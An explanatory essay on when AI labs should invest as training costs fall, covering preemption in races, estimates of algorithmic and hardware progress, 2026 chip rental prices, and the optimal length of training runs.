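# Investment timing and races between AI labs when costs are falling

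## The decision to invest now or wait for a lower price

A firm faces an investment timing problem when it can pay for a project today or pay less for the same project later. Waiting saves money but delays the project's earnings, and later earnings are worth less. A second firm facing the same choice gives the first another reason not to wait, because the rival may invest first and take some or all of the gains. AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, are in this position because the price of building a system of a given ability keeps falling and several labs want to be first with the next system.

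Long waits to adopt new technology are common in older industries. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the economic research, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking. Engineers developed it in 1949, but the first major American producer waited until 1964 to install one. The furnace accounted for 12.2% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. Price may not have been the only reason for the delay, since some economists think the firms were waiting for the technology to mature.

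*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) describes two competing firms deciding when to buy a new technology. A firm that waits gives up profit but may pay less, and it must consider what the other firm will do in the meantime. AI executives describe this concern about competitors in much the same way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses that exchange as the starting point for a model of two competing firms.

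### An invented project

Suppose a lab could build an AI system today for $1,000bn, and the cost halves every year, to $500bn after one year and $250bn after two. Success is worth $100bn on the day it comes, and the lab discounts later gains at 10% a year. These numbers are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic short. A frontier training run, the computation that produces a leading AI model, costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), so the invented project initially costs more than a thousand times as much.

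The rate of cost decline, written g, is the continuous yearly rate at which the cost of a fixed project falls. For a cost that halves every year, g is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The cost after t years, in billions of dollars, is then

C(t) = 1,000 × e^(−0.693t).

Discounting converts a future sum into its value today. A sum S received in t years is worth S × e^(−rt) now, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a player marks down later gains. At r = 10%, a prize of $100bn five years away is worth 100 × e^(−0.5), or $60.7bn. A patient player has a low discount rate. At 2% a year, the same prize is worth $90.5bn. The $100bn is shorthand for a stream of income, since a profit of $10bn a year for ever, discounted at 10%, is worth $100bn.

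Putting cost and prize together shows what the lab gets if it pays in a given year and wins the prize at once.

| Year in which the lab pays | Cost ($bn) | Prize minus cost on that day ($bn) | The same, valued today ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | −900 | −900 |
| 1 | 500 | −400 | −361.9 |
| 2 | 250 | −150 | −122.8 |
| 3 | 125 | −25 | −18.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 31.25 | 68.75 | 41.7 |

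If the lab invested in year 3 or earlier, it would lose money even without a rival. The cost equals the prize after 3.32 years. Investing in year 4 is profitable, but waiting until year 5 raises the profit from $25.1bn to $41.7bn in today's money, because the lab saves $31bn on the cost and loses much less than that through the delay.

The table is based on simplifying assumptions. The project is certain to work, the lab pays for it all at once, and the system gets cheaper but no better. Its price falls at the same rate whether or not anyone invests, although in practice the labs' own spending helps drive prices down. Any rival faces the same cost, prize and discount rate. An analyst can relax these assumptions one at a time, and will have to when studying real labs.

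### Paying, finishing and getting ahead

A sunk cost is money that the payer cannot get back. Most AI investment goes into data centers and chips, which a disappointed lab could sell or rent out, but a lab that regretted a training run would struggle to sell the model for anything near what it cost. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* follows the model versions sold through a large online marketplace between 2024 and 2026, and finds that newer versions from other firms take four fifths of the share that a version loses. Timing matters so much here because the costs are sunk. If a lab could recover its $62.5bn in year 5, paying in year 4 would commit it to very little. Sunk costs also make a lab's entry believable, because its rival knows that the lab would save nothing by withdrawing after it has spent the money.

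The entry date is when a lab commits the money and cannot get it back, and the arrival date is when the project delivers the technology. In the table they coincide, but a real project takes time to build. If it takes 18 months, a prize of $100bn on arrival is worth $86.1bn on the day the lab pays. A fixed building time therefore works much like a smaller prize, moving the earliest entry that does not lose money from 3.32 years to 3.54. The technology then arrives after about five years.

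A lab that enters later can also finish first if it builds faster. A lab that enters in year 4 and needs two years to build finishes in year 6, while a rival that enters six months later and needs only one year finishes in the middle of year 5. Hoppe describes an extension of Reinganum's model in which nobody knows the building time in advance, and a change in a firm's chance of finishing at any moment may alter when it chooses to start.

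The leader is the first lab to invest and the follower is the second. Each lab's role depends only on when it invests. If the leader invests in year 4 and the follower in year 6, the leader pays $62.5bn and the follower pays $15.6bn, a quarter as much. Whether the lower price is a good bargain depends on what the follower can still earn. Both firms may do well in an ordinary product market, but the loser of a winner-take-all race earns nothing from the technology, so a follower that arrives second gets no return on its investment.

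Preemption means investing earlier than one would like in order to be ahead of a rival. Suppose two labs are in a winner-take-all race and the first plans to enter in year 5, for a gain of $41.7bn in today's money. The second can enter about five weeks sooner, at 4.9 years. It then pays $33.5bn instead of $31.25bn, and its gain is worth $40.7bn today. It gives up about $1bn to take the whole prize, and the first lab gets nothing. The first lab can foresee this and has the same reason to enter even earlier. Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, points out that preemption is most remarkable when it is costly in this way, because the falling price gives each firm a reason to wait while its rival gives it a reason to invest sooner.

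Economists predict the outcome of such a contest by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player gains by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. The weakness of the ordinary version, the Nash equilibrium, is that it can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose the first lab warns the second, "If you enter in year 4, I will build the same system anyway, whatever it costs." If the second lab believes the warning and stays out, neither has a reason to change its plan. But if the second lab entered anyway and won, the first would have to spend $62.5bn on a system that earns it nothing, and it would not do so.

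A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes plans that depend on threats of this kind. It requires that no player would gain by changing its plan at any point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. The idea comes from the economist Reinhard Selten, and the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* describes it as a way to exclude equilibria that rest on empty threats or promises. For example, two labs may promise each other that they will wait until year 5, but if each would gain by breaking its promise at 4.9 years, the promise alone gives them little reason to expect each other to wait.

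### Where the models come from

Economists developed these models in the 1980s to explain when firms adopt a new machine that is getting cheaper. In Reinganum's model, each firm fixes its date in advance, while in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), the firms can react to each other. Later work added profits that rise and fall unpredictably, using the theory of real options, which values the right to invest later. The first formal models of AI races left out the choice of date. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), for example, each team chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues brought timing back by letting players wait to learn more about a risky technology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applied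 preemption timing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work a person can. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1985 paper, and Andrew Koh published two papers on racing AI firms in the summer and autumn of 2026.

### The steps of an analysis

To estimate when real labs will invest, an analyst starts with the simplest case and adds one complication at a time to show the effect of each. Some models deliberately leave out later complications. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a single firm that can pay a sunk cost for AI now or wait until the technology is better or cheaper. It omits rivals and financing limits to isolate the timing decision. The steps for analyzing a race between labs are as follows.

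1. Measure how fast the cost of one fixed project falls, and check whether it falls equally fast for every lab.
2. Find each lab's solo date, the entry date it would choose if it had no rival.
3. Add a rival and find each lab's break-even date, the earliest date at which it would rather invest than let the rival invest. Comparing these dates shows who can afford to go first.
4. Work out what each lab stands to gain or lose. The figure that counts is the prize gap: what a player gets if it wins minus what it gets if its rival wins. A lab that would be nearly as happy to see its rival succeed has little reason to hurry.
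5. Allow for returns that nobody can predict and for labs that cannot raise the money on the date they would like.
6. Add a danger that falls on everyone. Models usually express it as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet.
7. Check whether an agreement to wait would hold. One form of waiting is pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than one could, so that safety work can keep up.
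8. Work out what a regulation does to the dates, both for the labs it binds and for those out of its reach.
9. Compare the predicted dates with what people in experiments and firms in real markets have done.

### Dates that depend on assumptions

Given assumptions about the rate of cost decline, the size of the prize and the labs' discount rates, this analysis gives the date on which one lab enters and the date on which the other follows, if it ever does. It is often most useful for showing how far those dates move when an assumption changes. In the invented example, doubling the prize to $200bn brings forward the day when cost equals prize by one year, the time the cost takes to halve, from 3.32 years to 2.32. If the prize stays at $100bn but the cost halves every two years, that day is delayed to 6.64 years. An analyst with limited time should therefore worry more about the rate of cost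 decline than about the exact size of the prize.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The racing labs take 18 months, but they would take 69 under a common rule that sets the same share of computing power for research at every lab. Only the 69 months is a result of the model. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose that speed. Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

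These results depend heavily on the inputs. If a single lab cuts the share of its computing that goes to research from 50% to 25%, it arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it for its later work. If the period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, the labs would not choose the research share that Gan assumes for them, however strong the competition.

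Two careful models can also give directly conflicting results on how the risk of disaster affects a race. Tan concludes that the size of a disaster that would strike everyone has no effect on when the players deploy, because the loss reduces the leader's and the follower's payoffs equally and cancels out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough hazard rate makes all-out racing unsustainable, so firms pace themselves instead. Much of the disagreement comes from what a player can achieve by holding back. In Tan's model, a player who waits is still exposed to a disaster its rival may cause, so waiting gives it no protection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can stop and restart at any time, and a firm that pauses can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster. At intermediate hazard rates, both racing and pacing are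 equilibria in their model, so an analyst who wants to know which will happen has to find out what the labs expect of each other.

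## Measuring how fast the cost falls, and for whom

The hypothetical project gets cheaper every year because the project itself doesn't change. News about AI labs gives the impression that costs are rising, because each leading model tends to cost more than the one before. People often confuse the rising cost of staying at the frontier with the falling cost of reaching any fixed level of ability.

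The computation used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for computation. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds a slower rise in cost. The most expensive training run on record in July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, which means costs about doubled each year.

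The cost of a fixed ability has fallen, while the cost of frontier runs has risen. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training its language model GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, the open-source project nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, according to figures that Willison (2026) reproduces. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year for seven years. If a frontier run costs $100m today, next year's frontier run would cost $350m on Epoch AI's trend, while matching today's run would cost $40m at GPT-2's rate of decline. A timing model needs the falling cost, because it concerns when to buy one particular system.

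### Building the rate from its parts

The computing bill for a training run is the amount of computation the run needs divided by the amount a dollar buys. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed and better chips increase what a dollar buys, so the two improvements multiply. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 6, and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35 times, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47. The product is 4.05, so

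g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40,

and the cost halves every 0.693 / 1.40 years, or about six months. If both trends were at the low end of their ranges, the cost would halve in nine months. If both were at the high end, it would take less than four.

The hardware trend is the easier one to measure. For a newer estimate, Epoch AI added up the rated performance of the AI chips that manufacturers sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, covering 24 kinds of chip, and divided the total by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Rated performance is a theoretical peak, and real training runs get less. Replacing 1.35 with 1.49 raises g only from 1.40 to 1.50, because algorithms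 account for most of g.

Not every lab pays the average price. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip offered about 2.5 times as much rated performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of that gap may be profit margin, since Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what outside customers pay, but a lab inside Google does get the lower price. At g = 1.40, paying 2.5 times less is equivalent to waiting about eight months.

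The rate also covers only computing costs. When Epoch AI broke down the development costs of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in 2024, hardware made up 47–67%, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Salaries do not fall when chips improve. If staff made up 40% of a project's cost and their pay stayed the same while all other costs fell to a quarter in the first year, the total would fall by 45%, compared with 75% for computing alone.

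### Why the algorithmic rate is so uncertain

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates threefold annual algorithmic progress with a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024. Researchers estimate this rate in two main ways, and both have serious problems.

One method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and measure how fast the computation fell. Few models qualify at any one level, so a single pair can produce an absurd answer. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less computation. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be five to the twelfth power, or more than 200 million times. The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, which requires assumptions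 about how computation, ability and time are related. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method and estimates an improvement of 5 times a year for one family of models and 4 times for another. The interval for the second family runs from 1 to 10, where 1 would mean no progress.

Labs often keep their training computation secret, and tests stop being useful once models score near the top. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, reviews these problems and adds one that affects its author's earlier work. Estimates that assume every lab has equally good methods at any given time can be badly wrong, and one critic calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The essay's best guess for algorithmic progress is still 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the answer lies between 2 and 50. This is higher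 than the usual estimate of 3 times a year partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. The essay also attributes much of what people call algorithmic progress to better data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, that are close in value but measure different things. The first is for training computation, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied what users pay to run models on benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after the study removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Lower running costs matter to customers, but a lab deciding when to train a model needs the training estimate.

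There is also evidence that the rate depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. In small experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times to 26 times as training computation increased thirtyfold. The study attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs to two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, and both help large runs more than small ones. The study extrapolates a long way, from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to runs of 10^23. If it is right, labs with the most computing power have gained most from the industry's progress, and a small lab that waits a year should expect its costs to fall more slowly than the headline rate. This may also be why GPT-2, a very small model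 by today's standards, got cheaper by only 2.5 times a year.

The highest estimates are for catching up with an ability that some lab has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the models that set records for reaching a given score with the least computation. A LessWrong commenter on that estimate called 60× a year an overestimate but thought 3× too low for catching up.

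The table combines several estimates with a hardware improvement of 1.35 times a year. The GPT-2 figure is already in dollars, so it needs no adjustment. The last column shows when the cost of the invented $1,000bn project would fall to $100bn, the value of its prize.

| Estimate | g | Time for cost to halve | Cost equals prize after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.69 | 12 months | 3.3 years |
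| GPT-2, measured in dollars | 0.92 | 9.1 months | 2.5 years |
| Algorithms 2 times a year | 0.99 | 8.4 months | 2.3 years |
| Algorithms 3 times a year | 1.40 | 5.9 months | 1.6 years |
| Algorithms 6 times a year | 2.09 | 4.0 months | 1.1 years |
| Algorithms 10 times a year | 2.60 | 3.2 months | 0.9 years |
| Algorithms 60 times a year | 4.39 | 1.9 months | 0.5 years |

Costs fall more slowly in the invented example than at any of the measured rates in the table. Using Epoch AI's central figures would halve the example's waiting times.

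### What computing cost in 2026

All these rates assume that a unit of computing gets cheaper each year, but in 2026 the rent for AI chips rose. Renting an Nvidia B200 on the spot market cost 28% more in November than in May, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. On October 1, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200 and from $3.85 to $4.50 for the older H100, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Nvidia told investors in November that some customers were renewing leases on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. The price users pay for a model's output kept falling in the same period, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

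Demand probably explains the higher rents. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus late in the year. Comparing rents in May and November can miss a fall in the last few weeks, so both reports may be right.

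Memory made up 63% of a chip's component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Nebius raised its price for renting ordinary server memory by 41%. Electricity matters much less. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38bn to build and $0.9bn a year to operate. Even if the whole operating budget went on electricity, doubling the price of electricity would add only about $0.9bn a year.

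Rising rents weaken the case for waiting, but they would have to rise very fast to remove it. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and the rent for a given chip keeps rising 28% every six months. The rising rent reduces g by 0.49 a year, from 1.10 for algorithms alone to 0.61, and the cost still halves every 14 months. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, halving would take about three and a half years. Newer chips that do more work per dollar would offset some of the rent increase. Higher rents also raise the cost for a lab that owns its chips, because by using them it gives up the rent it could charge somebody else.

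The lab's decision also depends on how long it expects high prices to last. In year 4 the invented project costs $62.5bn and investing yields a profit of $37.5bn. If a shortage kept the cost at $62.5bn permanently, waiting would only delay that profit, so the lab should invest at once. If the shortage lasted one year and the cost halved the next year, the lab could invest in year 6 for $31.25bn. Its profit of $68.75bn would be worth $56.3bn in year 4, so it should wait. The smaller rise in 24-month contract prices suggests that in 2026 many buyers expected prices to fall.

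### Costs that fall only after a rival has paid

The invented example assumes that the price falls whether or not anyone invests. For a single lab, this is roughly true of the hardware and algorithm trends, because they would continue much the same without it. But much of the progress comes from the labs' combined research and spending on chips, so if every lab slowed down at once, the cost would probably fall more slowly too.

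Some savings depend on a particular rival's work. A follower can copy a method once the leader has shown that it works, build on a model whose weights the developer has published, or train on the outputs of a rival's model (often called distillation). These savings exist only after someone has paid to develop the original. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much these savings help labs with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

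Small labs save time by copying large labs' methods, and large labs copy small ones too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less computation. But copying has not eliminated research costs for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs.

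Distillation helps followers more than leaders. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from while using 3% of the computation. For broad ability in current models, Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces computation several-fold, probably by less than a factor of ten. Much smaller models lose ability, and the leader can keep its best model private. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

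In the invented example, falling prices alone reduce the cost for a follower that enters in year 6 to $15.6bn. If training on the leader's outputs cut that to a third, the follower would pay $5.2bn. The extra saving equals 1.6 years of ordinary price decline, but the follower gets it only if the leader has already finished. Each lab therefore has a reason to let the other go first, but if both wait, neither gets the discount. In a winner-take-all race the discount is worthless, because the follower has nothing left to win.

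### How far behind the followers are

In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many benchmarks. The lag varies by task and was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks may not have tested cyber capabilities, so the release does not show that Amodei was wrong.

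The lag also rises and falls in a cycle, which an average hides. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, a leader jumps ahead at the start of each new era, such as that of reasoning models, and others then work out what it did and close the gap. A lag measured just after a jump will therefore be longer than one measured a year later.

Four months is too short for the general trend to make a follower's project cheap. If costs fall fourfold each year, waiting four months saves 37%. Individual followers have saved much more. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Threefold yearly progress can't easily explain so large a saving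 in under six months. Some of it may come from copying or distillation, and some from GPT-5 having used more computation than it needed.

### Errors to check for

The wrong baseline can make progress look faster than it is for a particular lab. Suppose a new algorithm saves more computation the larger the training run. If runs grow every year, an analyst who keeps comparing it with the same old algorithm will measure an improvement every year, even though nobody has invented anything since. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the apparent gain would have been much smaller without the growth in computation. A lab planning a run of fixed size should therefore use an estimate for runs of that size.

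A real system may also lose value as better ones appear, whereas the invented prize is worth $100bn whenever the lab wins it. Matching GPT-2 now costs $73, for example, but hardly anyone would pay for such a model. If the invented prize halved every year along with the cost, the cost would always be ten times the prize, so no entry date would be profitable. If the lab instead aims for the current frontier each year, the cost of its project rises.

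Charging the full price of chips to one training run overstates the run's cost if the chips are still valuable afterwards. Suppose a lab buys $10bn of chips and uses them for a year, during which performance per dollar improves by 49%. New chips with the same performance then cost $6.7bn. If the lab's used chips are worth about that much, the project has cost it $3.3bn in lost value. The loss may be smaller in a shortage like that of 2026. Once the lab owns the chips, waiting no longer gets it cheaper hardware. It still benefits from better algorithms, but chips left idle in the meantime earn nothing.

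## Finding the best date for a lab without rivals

A lab with no rival can work out its best entry date from the cost curve, the size of the prize and its own discount rate. It should keep waiting as long as it would save more than it would lose by delaying a little longer. In the invented example, investing in year 5 was worth more than investing in year 4.

If the lab pays C(t) in year t and wins a prize V at once, its profit in today's money is

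e^(−rt) × (V − C(t)).

A short delay postpones the profit, which costs the lab r × (V − C) a year. It also lowers the price of the project, which saves g × C a year. At the best date the two are equal, so r(V − C) = gC, and the lab should invest when the cost has fallen to

C = rV / (r + g).

With a prize of $100bn, r = 0.10 and g = 0.693, the lab does best to invest when the project's cost has fallen to $12.6bn. That happens after 6.3 years, the lab's solo date, and the profit from investing then is worth $46.5bn today. In year 5 the cost is falling at a rate of $21.7bn a year, while delay costs $6.9bn a year, so the lab waits. At 6.3 years both rates are $8.7bn a year.

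The best date for a lab without rivals to invest is three years after the cost falls to the value of the prize, when the prize is worth about eight times the cost.

Investing too early loses more money than investing too late. If the lab invests two years before the solo date, the project is worth $32.2bn in today's money, $14.3bn less than at the best date. If it invests two years after, the project is worth $42.2bn, or $4.3bn less. By then most of the possible saving has already happened, and the lab loses only the interest on its profit.

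### How the date moves

The table keeps the starting cost at $1,000bn and the prize at $100bn on the day the lab wins it.

| Discount rate | Rate of cost decline | Cost when the lab invests ($bn) | Solo date (years) | Profit valued today ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.693 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 82.0 |
| 10% | 0.693 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 46.5 |
| 20% | 0.693 | 22.4 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| 10% | 0.347 (halves every two years) | 22.4 | 11.0 | 25.9 |
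| 10% | 0.92 (GPT-2's rate) | 9.8 | 5.0 | 54.6 |
| 10% | 1.40 (Epoch AI's central figures) | 6.7 | 3.6 | 65.2 |

A more patient lab waits longer because it loses less by delaying. At a discount rate of 2%, it invests when the project's cost has fallen to $2.8bn, more than two years later than the lab in the main example.

This effect depends on the prize being a fixed sum. If the prize is instead an income of $10bn a year for ever, a lab with a 2% discount rate values it at $500bn, while a lab with a 10% rate values it at $100bn. The formula then becomes C = 10 / (r + g), in billions, and the lab with the 2% rate invests after 6.2 years, slightly earlier than the lab with the 10% rate. An analyst therefore has to check whether the prize is a lump sum or a stream of income before concluding that a patient lab will wait.

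A higher g, meaning a faster decline in cost, can also make the best date earlier or later. In the table it makes the date earlier, because the project starts out far too expensive and has to become affordable first. Once a project is profitable, however, the prospect of faster decline is a reason to wait. Suppose the lab has reached year 5, when the project costs $31.25bn and is already profitable. It should invest immediately if the cost will fall by less than about 20% a year from then on, but wait another 1.3 years if the cost will keep halving every year.

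If the value of the prize falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year, the lab's best date is 6.6 years from now, a little later than before, because the project takes longer to become profitable. The shrinking prize lowers the present value of the profit to $8.5bn. Hurrying would avoid little of this loss, because the project is too expensive in the early years.

The formula also treats the prize as known in advance, and uncertainty about it usually adds a further reason to wait.

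### Projects that take time to run

If the project takes 18 months to build whenever it starts, the solo date moves from 6.3 to 6.5 years, and the technology arrives at 8.0 years. Labs with the same fixed building time finish in the order they start. A lab that starts later can finish first if the later start makes its work faster, as it does for a long computation on machines that keep improving.

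In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) ask whether someone with a large calculation should start now or wait and buy a faster computer later. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. They assume a fixed budget and, following a version of Moore's law, that the computing power it buys doubles every 18 months.

Suppose a job would take N years on today's machines and their speed grows at a continuous rate g. If the job begins after s years, it takes N × e^(−gs) years to run and finishes at

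s + N × e^(−gs).

Waiting one more day delays the start by a day but shortens the run by g days for each year it would last. Waiting therefore makes the job finish sooner as long as the run would last more than 1/g years. The best time to start is when the run would last 1/g years, which happens after ln(gN)/g years.

If computer speeds double every 18 months, 1/g is 26 months. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's computers should start immediately. One that would take 41.2 months should start after a year, on a new computer that needs 26 months to finish it. Waiting gets the result in about 38 months, 3.25 months sooner than starting immediately.

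The gain is much larger for a ten-year computation on machines whose speed doubles every year.

| Start (years from now) | Length of run (years) | Finish (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

Each delay in starting makes a lab finish earlier until year 2.8, after which further delay makes it finish later. A lab that starts today finishes even later than one that starts in year 5.

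A later starter can therefore overtake the leader only if the leader's run takes longer than 1/g. If speeds double every year, 1/g is 17 months. A rival that starts a few months after a two-year run begins can then finish first, but only by about a month, and a rival that starts a year later ties. If progress matches Epoch AI's central figures, 1/g is 8.6 months, and an 18-month run begun today would lose by three months to one begun about six months from now. This applies only to work that better chips and algorithms speed up, which excludes tasks such as pouring the concrete for a data center.

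### Starships and the fear of leaving too soon

Science fiction has long described the same problem. In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus", discussed in Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), travelers reach Alpha Centauri and find that people who left later in faster ships have already settled there. If every crew expects a faster ship to overtake it, perhaps none will ever leave, a dilemma that Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) calls an incentive trap.

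Kennedy's example is a trip of six light years to Barnard's Star. At 150 kilometers per second it would take 12,000 years. If attainable speed doubled every century, a crew could wait 690 years and then make the trip in 100, arriving after 790 years, according to a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams. The best plan is only slightly better. In another passage, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) reproduces, Kennedy recommends leaving in about 635 years and traveling for 145, a total of 780. The rule gives nearly the same answer, since 1/g is 144 years when speed doubles every century. (Kennedy puts growth at 1.4% a year, which would double speed every 50 years. The figure probably refers to energy, which rises with the square of speed.)

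The trap has a way out because waiting eventually stops helping. A ship that leaves at the best moment arrives before any ship that leaves earlier or later. In a reply to readers of Centauri Dreams, Kennedy added that the calculation could be crucial when groups race to colonize the same world, because a group that leaves at the wrong time could arrive last.

The answer depends on g, and estimates of g differ widely. The astrophysicist René Heller drew a growth curve from a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one meter per second, to the space probe Voyager 1, which was leaving the solar system at 17 kilometers per second in 2015. On that curve, speed doubles every 15 years. With Kennedy's starting speed, the best departure would then be in about 137 years instead of 635, and the trip would take 22 years. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that spacecraft leaving Earth have become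 hardly any faster since the 1960s. If that reader is right and speeds have stopped rising, there is no reason to wait. Estimates of algorithmic progress in AI also vary widely, so a lab that bases its plans on being overtaken takes a similar risk.

### How long a training run should last

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, apply this reasoning to AI. They reverse the problem. Gottbrath and colleagues fix the amount of work and look for the earliest finish, while Sevilla and colleagues fix the finishing date and look for the most computation per dollar. A lab that buys its chips at time S and trains until a deadline T gets computation in proportion to

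e^(gS) × (T − S).

Starting later gives it better chips but less time to use them. The best length for the run, T − S, is again 1/g.

The result depends on what improves while the lab waits. In the 2022 estimates, hardware performance per dollar grew at a continuous rate of 0.281 a year, algorithmic efficiency at 0.541 and training budgets at 1.03. When several grow at once, their rates add, and the best training run is shorter.

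| What improves while the lab waits | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Adding chips during a run cancels the effect of growing budgets, because a lab can start now and spend next year's money on new chips when it comes. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added the last case, in which a lab can update its chips but has to keep the training method it started with. Algorithmic progress still gives that lab a reason to start late, and it cuts the best run length from 3.6 years to 10.2 months.

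Epoch AI updated the estimate in 2025, assuming faster algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, and leaving out growing budgets because labs can add chips as they go. The new limit was 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times for the largest language models had been growing by 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so if runs stop getting longer, labs will have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

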